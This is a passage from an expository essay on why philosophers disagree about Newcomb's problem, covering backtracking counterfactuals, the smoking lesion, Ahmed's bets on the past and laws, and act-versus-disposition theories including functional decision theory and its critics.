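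Differences in notation explain even less of the disagreement. Causal theorists have written their theory in several notations and still agree on taking both boxes. Many of Gardner's readers disagreed about the problem without using any formal theory.

### Experts who accept the same conditions

If vagueness were the main cause of the dispute, experts who worked from an exact description should mostly agree. James Joyce, a causal theorist, published such a description in 2018. It has five conditions, and Neal compares them with his own. Two of them concern the predictor's examination of the player's brain. The other three correspond to these requirements:

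- The predictor makes the forecast and fills the boxes before the player deliberates, and nobody can change the contents later.
- The predictor is reliable both about people who take one box and about people who take two, and nothing that players know about themselves alters this.
- Players are free to reconsider and may reach a new conclusion.

Joyce, who favors taking both boxes, allows the predictor to be somewhat more accurate about one kind of player than the other, but this makes no difference to the dispute.

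Ahmed takes only the opaque box, but not because he has a looser description of the problem. He holds that nobody facing the problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from the other people who face it, which is nearly the same as the condition that players have no private knowledge. He accepts that a fair comparison must be between players with equal opportunities. For him, players have equal opportunities if their choices are equally good evidence about the money, and on average the one-boxers among them are richer. Two-boxers compare players whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and among those players the two-boxer is always $1,000 richer. Ahmed and the two-boxers disagree about which comparison matters to a rational choice, and no further detail about the predictor would settle that.

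The 2020 survey also counts against this explanation for specialists, since none of the 22 at comparable departments called the question too unclear to answer. The explanation works better for people such as Slate's writer, who would take two boxes if the predictor were a statistician and probably one if it were a genie. It may also account for part of the split among people new to the problem, which experimenters can check by varying the wording.

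### Whether concrete cases favour two boxes

Neal thinks that once people see how a feasible predictor works, they should all agree to take both boxes. He tries to persuade them through a series of cases. In the first, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking does no harm. Nearly everyone agrees that Susan, who enjoys smoking, should smoke. Neal then supposes that everyone wants to smoke and that the lesion affects people's decision rule rather than their desires. Next he turns to the boxes, first with a predictor who makes the same forecast for everyone and finally with the one who sorts players into groups.

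The predictor who makes a single forecast fills every opaque box if most people in the population take one box, and leaves every opaque box empty if most take two. Suppose players know that the majority is 80 per cent, but have no idea which way it goes. A typical player who takes one box has evidence that most people do the same:

P(full | one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Taking both boxes likewise makes it 80 per cent probable that the opaque box is empty, so EDT recommends taking one. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. This should trouble people who favour one-boxing because one-boxers have tended to get rich, but it need not trouble evidential theorists who rely on the 80 per cent probability. When the predictor sorts players into groups, one-boxers again have the better record. In the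 example above, 77 per cent of them find the million, compared with 23 per cent of two-boxers.

The agreement about Susan is also less helpful than it seems. Many evidential theorists say she should smoke because she can feel her desire for a cigarette and infer from it that she probably has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it. This argument, known as the tickle defence, does not apply when the lesion affects people's decision rules, because Susan then learns which rule she follows only by deciding. Neal suspects that people approve of Susan's smoking because they think causally, and that the tickle defence came afterwards. That may be true of many people, but evidential theorists can accept the verdict without accepting the causal reason for it.

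Ahmed thinks a lesion could not encourage smoking by influencing people's decision rules. It would also have to encourage smoking among people who had never heard of the link with cancer, and preferring CDT to EDT would make no difference to them. Neal replies with a story in which everyone has always believed in the link and wants to smoke, so only their decision rules could explain why some smoke and others abstain.

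Neal uses an example from the philosopher John Pollock to get from known causes to unknown ones. In the example, a gene explains the predictor's success, and players can take a test to learn which variant they have. Pollock claims that players should take both boxes whatever the result, so they should also take both without the test. Neal agrees, and guesses that others disagree because they cannot picture the countless shared influences a real predictor's success would depend on. He thinks these people fall into what Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking", acting as though a choice could affect something already settled.

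Ahmed answers that players face different problems before and after the test, because their choice is evidence about the contents of the box only before it. Anyone who treats that difference as irrelevant has already assumed that EDT is wrong. So when the predictor uses categories, Neal's argument presupposes a causal intuition that one-boxers reject. His argument about simulation avoids this objection, because EDT and CDT both recommend one box in that case. Neal says that his main support for CDT is intuition about how causes work. He thinks that EDT's recommendations probably first differ from his in the case of the lesion that affects decision rules, and he suggests that the debate should concentrate on that case because it is simpler than the boxes. An evidential theorist who would refuse to smoke in that case disagrees with Neal even though its causes are fully specified.

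## The explanation from different views of causation and control

One-boxers and two-boxers may agree about every detail of the case and still disagree about what the player's choice can influence. Two-boxers think the choice determines only whether the player gets the extra $1,000. Some one-boxers think the player also has a kind of control over the million, even though the predictor filled the box or left it empty yesterday. If this difference explains the disagreement, the dispute is about causation, or about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently.

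### Two readings of the same sentence

Suppose a player is about to take both boxes, and the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. Whether it is true that "if I took one box, I would be a millionaire" depends on what else we change when we imagine the player taking one box. Either the predictor made a different forecast and the box contains the million, or the forecast was wrong and the box is still empty.

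| What we keep the same | What else changes | What the player gets by taking one box | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past, including the forecast and the empty box | The predictor is wrong this time | $0 | No |
| The predictor's accuracy | The predictor forecast one-boxing and filled the box | $1,000,000 | Yes |

Philosophers call a statement of the kind in the lower row a backtracking counterfactual, because it works back from a different act to a different past. Ordinary English allows such statements. *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows an example from the philosopher Kent Bach, in which a man who insists on eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. He can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten.

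David Lewis thought counterfactuals were vague, but that most contexts call for a standard way of making them precise. The blogger thiagovscoelho illustrates this with a match in *Against Newcomb* (2025). "If the match hadn't been struck, it wouldn't have lit" is the standard kind, while "if the match hadn't lit, it wouldn't have been struck" backtracks and needs a special context. On Lewis's standard rules, we imagine a world whose history is the same as ours until shortly before the act, when a small departure leads the person to act differently. By then the predictor has already left the opaque box empty, so it is false that the person would have become a millionaire by acting differently.

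One-boxers and two-boxers can both accept the sentence "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", which uses "will" rather than "would". It describes what to expect on learning that one takes one box. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes Lewis's remark that one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals like this one. Lewis said that two-boxers are convinced instead by the counterfactual that they would be $1,000 poorer if they took only one box.

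Gibbard and Harper also held the past fixed, which has an odd result for a player who has not decided. Such a player has excellent evidence for each of the conditionals "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" and "if I were to take both, I would get only a thousand". Yet on Gibbard and Harper's reading, the one about the act that the player will not perform must be false. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English works this way but lets them stipulate the meaning, since the conditional is a technical part of their formula. They must then explain why a conditional with that meaning should guide choice.

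Dorst argues that their formula recommends one box. On the usual semantics, a counterfactual is true when its second half holds in the nearest possible worlds where its first half does. If the predictor is right in every nearby world, the opaque box is full in the nearest world where the player takes only that box, and empty in the nearest world where the player takes both. Dorst values a million at 100 and a thousand at 10, and so gets 100 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing.

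This explanation depends on which possible worlds count as near to the actual one. Under Lewis's rules, a world where yesterday went exactly as it did and the predictor makes a rare mistake is nearer than a world where yesterday went differently. Dorst objects that players who think the predictor is often wrong in nearby worlds cannot be confident that the predictor is right in this one. But they can, just as someone can trust a railway timetable and still think it would have been wrong if the driver had set off early.

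A causal theorist could also state the theory without counterfactuals. Dorst gives a reason to do so. If I went to the zoo today, it would have been true a year ago that I was one year away from going, but nobody thinks the visit would cause anything last year.

### Horgan's stalemate

The philosopher Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that players should use the backtracking reading when they choose. He did not believe that the choice causes the forecast, but in a passage that Price quotes, he recommended "acting as if one's present choice could causally influence the being's prior prediction". Because players are almost certain that the forecast is right, he thought they should compare only the outcomes in which it is right.

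Horgan also accused two-boxers of arguing in a circle. They say a one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer by taking both boxes. When asked why this should matter to someone who is choosing, they offer another counterfactual that holds the past fixed.

By 1985 he had concluded that one-boxers could not win the debate either. He set out two arguments about what is in the player's power, which thiagovscoelho quotes in full. Both assume that the predictor is certain to be right.

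The two-boxer's argument starts from the contents of the opaque box. If it is full, players have the power to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one. If it is empty, they can get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking only the opaque one. Either way, the best result in their power comes from taking both.

One-boxers argue from the predictor's accuracy. Even without knowing which they will choose, players know that they will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. One-boxers conclude that players have no power to make the forecast wrong. Players can still choose how many boxes to take, so they have the power to get $1,000,000 or $1,000, but not $1,001,000 or nothing. On this view, taking one box gives the best result in their power.

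"Power" has the same two readings as the sentence about the millionaire. For the two-boxer, a result is in the player's power if the player could reach it from the actual past. For the one-boxer, the result must also be compatible with an accurate forecast. Two-boxers defend the first meaning by saying that players cannot change what is already in the box, which assumes that the past should be held fixed. One-boxers defend the second by saying that no player defies the predictor, which likewise assumes that the predictor is accurate.

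In a later essay, Horgan called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between two principles of rationality. Such a conflict would not by itself show that the problem has no correct answer.

thiagovscoelho rejects the one-boxer's starting point. He argues that nobody can know that a forecast will match a choice except by knowing the forecast and the choice. This seems too strict, because a shopper can know that the two shoes in a sealed box match without knowing their colour. He adds that if some mechanism guarantees the match, either the player has no real choice or the player cannot know that the match will hold this time. But the predictor's earlier players were just as free to deliberate, and the predictor was right about them. Their record is evidence about the next player too.

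*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to break the stalemate with a principle about aims. According to the principle, an aim that one can state only with a counterfactual justifies an act only by producing an aim that one can state without a counterfactual. Suppose a businessman wants to make more money than his rival would have made in his place, and believes the rival would have made $1 million. He then also aims to make more than $1 million. This second aim rules out an easy deal worth $900,000, but it does not help him choose between an honest deal worth $2 million and a dishonest one worth $3 million.

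Players who have decided to take both boxes believe the opaque box is empty, so they think they would get nothing by taking it alone. This gives them the ordinary aim of getting more than nothing. But they also believe that if they do take only the opaque box, they will get a million, so this aim gives them no reason to prefer taking both.

A two-boxer could name a different ordinary aim, such as having the contents of both boxes. The one-boxer will ask why anyone who cares only about money should want that when the total will probably be smaller. The two-boxer will answer that the total would be smaller still without the $1,000. This returns them to the counterfactual they started from, as Horgan described.

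Some philosophers have questioned whether the two readings separate one-boxers from two-boxers. John Martin Fischer claimed that two-boxers could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this defence fails.

### The gene that causes smoking and cancer

Arguments about the boxes themselves have reached a stalemate, but other cases might show which reading should guide a choice. Two-boxers have long relied on the case of Susan, a smoker. In the version Price discusses, the common cause of smoking and cancer is a gene rather than a lesion.

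To take invented numbers, everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does. Sixty per cent of smokers have it, compared with 10 per cent of people who abstain. Smoking is worth 10 to her, and cancer costs her 1,000. If her choice is evidence about her genes in the same way as other people's, the EDT formula gives

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.6 × 1,000 = −590

V(abstain) = 0 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −100

EDT then recommends that she abstain. CDT recommends that she smoke, because if g is her degree of belief that she has the gene, smoking is worth 10 − 1,000g and abstaining is worth −1,000g. Smoking is therefore better by 10 whatever g is, just as taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

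If we hold the correlation fixed, we can say that Susan would lack the gene if she did not smoke, but hardly anyone would give up cigarettes for that reason. Price, who would take one box from a nearly infallible predictor, thinks it absurd that she could cause herself to lack the gene. One-boxers like him find causal reasoning as compelling as anyone else does, so they need to explain why they do not follow it in Newcomb's problem.

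Many of them rely on the tickle defence. Another answer is that a person's decision theory may influence the predictor's forecast but cannot influence which genes the person inherited. Sjölander represents this difference with arrows in a causal diagram.

Price proposes a test that fits this difference. We imagine assigning people at random to follow EDT or CDT, and compare how well the two groups do. In the medical case, both groups contain the same proportion of people with the gene. If that is 30 per cent, people who smoke average 10 − 300 = −290 and people who abstain average −300, so abstaining gains nothing. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who can tell which theory each player follows will put the million in the box for the EDT group. Price thinks one should follow the evidence only where the EDT group does better in such a comparison. On this view, a person could consistently smoke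 and take one box.

Two-boxers can answer, as they did about Sjölander's policymaker, that the random assignment comes before the forecast, while the player's choice comes after it.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger try to tie the choice more closely to what came before it. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball has gone. They argue that a rational person's beliefs and intentions fit together over time, so the forecast and the choice have a common cause in the player's psychology, and they conclude that the usual argument for two boxes is mistaken. But the gene is a common cause too, so a one-boxer who treats the cases differently has to say that the player's own reasoning is a special kind of common cause, perhaps because the player is still carrying it out.

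Paul Horwich gave a different reply in 1985. One can change the medical case so that the woman's urges give her no evidence, but he thought this made the case too unrealistic for anyone's intuitions about it to have authority. He considered Newcomb's problem unrealistic in exactly the same way, so his reply also weakens any intuition about the boxes.

### Causation from the chooser's point of view

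Price thinks that the conflict between EDT and CDT comes from treating causation as something entirely separate from the evidence available to a person who is choosing. He suggests that B causally depends on A just in case an expert deciding whether to bring about A would take

P(B | A) ≠ P(B)

The expert is somebody who has the relevant evidence and weighs it correctly from the chooser's position. In the medical case, the expert would find that abstaining does not change the probability of having the gene, so having the gene does not causally depend on abstaining. With the boxes, the expert would find that a full opaque box is much more probable given one-boxing. By this definition, the choice influences the contents, and CDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does.

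Price expects critics to say that this merely changes the meaning of "cause". He answers with a comparison to chance. Someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 if you bet on heads and win, or $50 if you bet on tails and win. Heads has an expected value of $50 and tails $25. You then learn from a reliable crystal ball that when you bet on this coin, it lands tails 99 per cent of the time. The expected values are now $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails. Lewis thought that in cases like this a person's beliefs should follow the crystal ball and not the known chance. Price asks why Lewis did not also let the evidence take priority over causation.

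A causal theorist has a good answer: holding the facts fixed also favours tails. Someone who wins by betting on tails would have won nothing by betting on heads, because the coin would have landed the same way.

Price therefore makes the contents of the opaque box depend on a fair coin tossed at midnight. The box will contain $1 million if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. The crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails for 99 per cent of the people who take one box, and heads for 99 per cent of those who take both. This time a causal theorist can say that a winning one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Price admits that his opponents might defend their position on this point. The comparison with chance supports him only if one already doubts that the one-boxer would have had more.

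James Joyce tells the rich one-boxer that she would have got the million whatever she did, so her choice cost her $1,000. Huw Price denies this. On his view, she would have got only $1,000 had she taken both boxes. He allows people to keep the ordinary notion of causation, but thinks that they should then accept exceptions to causal decision theory.

In an essay in the 2018 collection, Price and Yang Liu turn this into a dilemma for causal theorists. If causation is relative to the chooser, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking one box. If causation is objective and independent of choosers, Price and Liu find it mysterious why it should determine which choice is rational.

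Jack Spencer suggests in his review of *Newcomb's problem* that rational people try to choose the option with the most actual value, which is the value that would result from choosing it. Causation matters because it determines what would result, so its importance is not a brute fact. This reply draws on *Why Take Both Boxes?*, in which Spencer and Wells reject the causal version of dominance and defend two-boxing on this ground instead. However, taking both boxes has the greater actual value only if "would" holds the past fixed, and Price and Horgan would read it differently.

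The conflict therefore does not vanish under the new definition, because a two-boxer can state the dominance argument without mentioning causes at all.

### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Ahmed takes a more direct approach than Price. He accepts that the choice has no causal influence on the contents of the box, but denies that this matters. He thinks players' opportunities depend on what their choices are evidence for, not on what is already in their boxes.

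Spencer objects in his review of *Newcomb's problem* that one could improve people's opportunities, in Ahmed's sense, by deceiving them. Convincing poor people that hard work will make them rich would give them a new opportunity even if they had no chance of becoming rich. He also thinks that a player choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 has better opportunities than one choosing between nothing and $1,000. This is a strong objection to Ahmed's use of the word "opportunity", although Ahmed could drop the word and still recommend taking one box.

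Ahmed's examples involving deterministic laws are harder for causal theorists to answer. If the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle everything that happens later. In a case he published in 2014, the player is certain that the laws are deterministic and must take one of two bets. Both bets are about P, the statement that the past was such as to cause the player to take Bet 2 now.

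| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 because the player cannot influence the past and Bet 1 is better whether P is true or false. But anyone who takes Bet 1 makes it certain that P is false, and loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. EDT recommends Bet 2, and it is hard to see a case for Bet 1 when it always loses.

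Ahmed also constructed bets about the laws themselves. Suppose L states the true laws, the player is certain of L, and a correct bet for or against L pays $1. The player bets on L and wins. By Lewis's rules, if the player had bet against L, the past would have been the same and a law would have been broken. L would then have been false, so that bet would have won too. By the same reasoning, a player who bets against L and loses would also have lost by betting on L. CDT therefore ranks the two bets equally, although one is certain to win and the other certain to lose. If the prize for correctly betting against L were a cent larger, CDT would recommend betting against L to anyone who thought they might bet on L.

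The two readings of the counterfactual matter again in these cases. In a deterministic world, acting differently would require either a different past or a broken law. Lewis accepted the broken law. A causal theorist could hold the laws fixed instead, but then the past would depend on the choice, and a predictor's forecast might too if it relied on those laws. Adam Elga has argued that no single way of imagining oneself acting differently both gives the sensible answer to a bet on the laws and recommends taking two boxes when the prizes depend on the same laws.

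Causal theorists could reply that players should ignore outcomes that they know to be impossible. Nobody can take Bet 1 and win, so this rule favours Bet 2, and it still allows two-boxing against a predictor who might be wrong. But the rule's advice changes suddenly when the predictor is perfect. A player would take both boxes if the predictor errs once in a billion games, but only one if the predictor cannot err. Lewis, who would take both however reliable the predictor was, could not accept that change.

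Horgan was therefore too pessimistic in one respect. Each side can support its reading with cases other than the boxes, two-boxers with the gene and one-boxers with the bets on the past. These cases have not ended the dispute, because each side has found reasons to treat the other's best example as special.

### What would make specialists favour two boxes

Different views about control could easily produce a lasting split, but they do not explain why specialists so strongly favour taking both boxes. That would require some further reason why specialists are more likely to hold the past fixed.

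Education may explain why decision theorists favour two boxes more than other philosophers do. Decision theorists learn Lewis's rules for counterfactuals and a version of CDT that depends on similar rules, while other philosophers may switch between the two readings of counterfactuals, as people do in everyday speech. If this is right, philosophers of language and metaphysicians who learned Lewis's rules should also favour two boxes more than their colleagues do.

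The influence may also have gone the other way, with specialists holding the past fixed in their formulas because they already thought two-boxing was right. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis developed CDT after Nozick's article, and one advantage of their theory was that it recommended two boxes. Gardner's 37 two-boxers wrote in 1973, before CDT existed and six years before Lewis published his account of why the past should normally be held fixed. Specialists who take one box presumably know that account as well as those who take two.

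Some experts who disagree about Newcomb's problem agree about what the choice can influence. Lewis and Ahmed both hold that it has no effect on the contents of the opaque box. They disagree about whether a player who knows this should still treat the choice as a reason to expect the million, and something other than their views of causation must explain that disagreement.

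## The explanation from judging acts or judging dispositions

Two-boxers may be judging the player's act, while one-boxers are judging what kind of person it is best to be. Both could then be right, because taking both boxes could be the better act even if a tendency to take one is the better disposition. In his review of the 2018 collection *Newcomb's problem*, Jack Spencer notes that most contributors think rationality applies first to choices. Two contributors, Chrisoula Andreou and Preston Greene, explore the view that it applies first to dispositions.

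### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They think their larger winnings show that two-boxers are mistaken. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the money for irrational people. He quoted Gibbard and Harper's remark that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", since the choice does not cause the reward.

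Lewis concluded that one-boxers, unlike two-boxers, did not have to accept this moral. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people he expects to do what is irrational according to EDT. If taking one box is irrational, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. Taking one box is then strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. If taking both is irrational, the million goes to two-boxers, and EDT recommends taking both. If the options tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million, and taking both is better by $1,000. Each case contradicts its own assumption, so nobody could run such a game.

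An evidential theorist who is about to choose never expects the irrational choice to pay more, but a causal theorist facing Newcomb's problem does. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff, because each side can consistently keep its own view of whether ending up richer shows that a choice was rational.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that the predictor gives the million to anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, so it does not reward irrationality as such. Greene thinks causal theorists should accept that rational people do worse in this game, and he reads Lewis, Gibbard and Harper as saying only that.

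Two-boxers also object that comparing their winnings with those of one-boxers is unfair, because the one-boxers had more money in front of them. Spencer describes a game in which this reply fails. A player may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The predictor put $100 in B if it expected the player to take A, and in A if it expected the player to take B. If it expected the player to take the envelope, it tossed a coin to decide which box got the $100. A player who thinks that A and B are equally likely to hold the money values each at $50, so CDT permits either box and rules out the envelope. Yet people who take a box almost always get nothing, although they had as much money in front of them as the people who took the envelope. Comparing winnings is therefore a stronger objection to CDT here than in Newcomb's problem, though Joyce has tried to answer it.

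### Two professors and their shocks

Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020) turns the taunt into a short play. Professor Causey, a causal theorist, keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets and getting shocks. He explains to a visitor, Ms Neutra, that each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and sets itself accordingly.

| | Scanner forecast a touch | Scanner forecast no touch |
|---|---|---|
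| Touch the outlet | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Leave it alone | Worse shock | Nothing |

Touching the outlet has the better payoff in both columns of the table. However, the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody, and the children and first-year students who leave the outlets alone never get a shock. Causey admits all this but still touches the next outlet.

Professor Evidentia, an evidential theorist, then prepares to fire a stun gun at Neutra for Neutra's own good. Last week a device forecast whether she would fire. If it forecast that she would not, it gave Neutra twenty shocks then. Evidentia reasons that if she fires, Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she doesn't, twenty. Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, but Evidentia blocks her ears, because either answer would persuade her that firing was pointless,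 and the device would have foreseen this and given the twenty shocks.

Both professors seem absurd, but their choices have the same structure, so someone who condemns Causey's reasoning should apparently approve of Evidentia's. Elga suspects irrelevant details distort our intuitions about at least one of the cases, and he does not recommend looking for a theory that condemns both. He thinks anyone who defends CDT or EDT should also explain why the opposite verdict is tempting.

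Judging dispositions might provide such an explanation for Causey. Elga mentions that a causal theorist can criticise Causey for not turning himself into someone who leaves outlets alone, or for continuing to work in that building, and still hold that each touch is rational. This does not work for Evidentia, because she is asking what her act would be evidence for, not what kind of person to be.

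### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Suppose someone who accepts CDT learns of the game before the predictor makes the forecast, and can take a pill that guarantees one-boxing. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the pill raises expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. CDT recommends taking the pill because it will affect the forecast, even though CDT classifies the later act of one-boxing as a mistake.

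In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) contrast this with the chance to make a binding promise not to smoke in the smoking lesion case. A causal theorist would refuse, because the promise would do nothing to prevent cancer. Parfit's point therefore lets two-boxers agree that it is better to be a one-boxer without agreeing that it is better to abstain from smoking.

*Why one-box?*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, distinguishes winning agents from winning decisions. The writer who opens it sympathises with both sides and says a two-boxer can accept that one-boxers are the winning agents. The two-boxer credits a decision only with the winnings it causes and attributes the rest to the player's character at the time of the forecast. One reply asks what the two-boxer would do if the predictor offered to spare their daughter's life instead of paying a million. This raises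 the stakes, but the two-boxer can still say that what happens to her depends on the player's earlier character, not the present decision.

### Theories that judge plans

A two-boxer can agree with this because a good disposition might lead to a bad act. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier denied that a disposition could lead to a bad act if it was rational to adopt. Greene restates Gauthier's proposal as the rule that one should carry out a plan if following it maximises expected utility at some earlier time. Before the forecast, the best plan is to take one box. But Gauthier did not specify the earlier time, and after the forecast the best plan is to take both boxes.

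In 1993, Gauthier retreated to the view that carrying out a plan is rational only if doing so leaves a person better off than never having committed to it. People who promise to repay a rescuer should still pay, because they are better off than if they had made no promise and received no help. But someone whose threat has failed need not carry it out, which makes the threat less believable when it is made.

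Edward McClennen (1990) tied the plan to a resolution the person has actually made. A player who hears about the game before the prediction resolves to take one box, and later does so because of that resolution. His account has a serious gap, because in the usual story the player learns about the predictor only once the boxes are on the table. Without an earlier resolution, McClennen's theory recommends taking both boxes.

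Christopher Meacham (2010) replaced actual resolutions with hypothetical ones. His cohesive decision theory tells people to follow the strategy that they would have bound themselves to before they had any evidence. A strategy CS assigns an act to every possible decision problem, and its value is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

Here w is a way the world might be, u(w) is its value, and ic is the person's initial degree of belief. Meacham left open whether the colon stands for a causal or an evidential connection. Greene argues that the evidential reading gives the wrong advice about smoking. On the causal reading, the strategy affects the forecast only if the person adopts it before the forecast, and somebody without any evidence doesn't know the date. If p is the initial probability of adopting the strategy before the forecast and the predictor is almost perfect, a one-boxing strategy gains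 about p × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is better only if p is above 0.001. Greene sees no clear way to assign p a value.

### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing drugs, who varies one thing and measures the effect. He uses James Joyce's version of the problem to illustrate the choice of what to vary. In it, a psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill on Monday, having put $1,000,000 in your bank account the previous Friday if he expected you to refuse. If an experimenter varies only the act and holds the bank balance fixed, accepting the bill makes people $1,000 richer. If the experimenter varies the decision theory people follow, starting before Friday, people whose theory recommends refusing the bill end up far richer.

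This second experiment resembles the comparisons Price and Sjölander proposed, and two-boxers can give the same reply, that the player chooses after the forecast. Greene attributes the dispute to a disagreement about whether to vary acts or decision theories, and says both sides can use causal expected utility. He favours varying theories because he finds it odd to treat rationality as an obstacle to doing well. He thinks that among people with the same aims, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should be the most rational.

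He finds a precedent in Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. If they choose at random, they win half the time. Most people say heads and do much better, although nobody can derive "heads" from the axioms of rational choice. Schelling thought the best available rule was rational whatever its justification.

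Greene's method depends on when the predictor made the forecast. If that was before the player was born, the player's decision theory cannot have influenced the forecast, and Greene says that comparing players' winnings no longer tests their rationality.

### Functional decision theory

FDT avoids this dependence on timing. Yudkowsky and Soares, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one of them, working correctly, showing an answer other than 7336 should imagine the other showing that answer too. A good predictor has a model of the player's reasoning, so Yudkowsky and Soares think a player who imagines choosing differently should also imagine a different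 forecast.

They write CDT and FDT in nearly the same form:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(output of the decision function = a))

V is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, and "do" means imagining setting the variable to a and changing whatever depends on it. In CDT, the change affects only what the act causes. In FDT, it also affects the forecast, because the predictor's model gives the same output, so FDT recommends taking one box. FDT also recommends smoking, because the change does not affect a lesion.

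FDT needs a map of what depends on a function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for drawing one, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in FDT.

### When the million is in view

Making both boxes transparent can test whether one-boxers are judging dispositions. Gibbard and Harper discussed a version in which the player learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 after seeing both boxes full. The player now sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other.

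CDT and EDT recommend taking both, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. For a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, and a player who would take both if the million were missing, the calculation is:

Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take it: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Although the player can see the million, the calculation still includes cases in which it is missing, because the player is evaluating a way of responding to a full box. People who would respond by taking both boxes seldom see a full one.

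| Theory | What it judges | Opaque box | Million in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Acts | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT | Acts | One box | Both boxes |
| Gauthier (1986), from before the forecast | Dispositions or plans | One box | Leave the $1,000 |
| McClennen | Actual resolutions | One box if resolved in time, otherwise both | Leave the $1,000 if resolved in time, otherwise take it |
| Meacham, causal reading | Strategies | One box if p is above 0.001 | Leave the $1,000 if p is high enough |
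| Greene | Decision theories | One box | Leave the $1,000 |
| FDT | Outputs of a decision procedure | One box | Leave the $1,000 |

Causal theorists can also use the taunt against evidential theorists when the boxes are transparent. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, Erica, who has taken one box, asks Chloe why she isn't rich, and Chloe reminds her of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Evidential theorists predictably leave that game with $1,000, while people who would have left the $1,000 behind get the million. Lewis's proof does not help evidential theorists here, because it relied on the choice being evidence about the million. They have to answer, as Gibbard and Harper did, that the predictor favours people who choose badly. An evidential theorist would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the boxes, much as Evidentia blocked her ears.

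Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the $1,000 by comparing it with a problem they take from Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, the passenger gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. The driver can tell that followers of either theory would do this, so she leaves them behind. Many people think the passenger should pay, although most would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this inconsistent, but they acknowledge that the desert case has moral overtones. A two-boxer could say that the cases differ because the passenger owes the driver the money and nobody owes the predictor $1,000.

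### Objections to leaving the $1,000

William MacAskill believes that FDT has several fatal problems. In *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019), he argues that every form of it violates what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that people who know exactly what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most. He treats this principle as a basic constraint on any decision theory.

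Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use an example that shows how much money an agent can lose through the violation. A blackmailer has started a program that will publish something damaging, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only when she expects the victim to pay. If the chance of her wrongly expecting payment is 0.0009, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. FDT recommends refusing even when the victim already has the letter, knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and will lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Their answer shows that the policy is good, but MacAskill's principle is about what to do once the letter has arrived.

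Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, thinks FDT is wrong for similar reasons. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a man who is sure that having a child would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore advises him to have the child, although he already exists and having the child can only make his life worse. Some defenders of FDT accept this advice as well.

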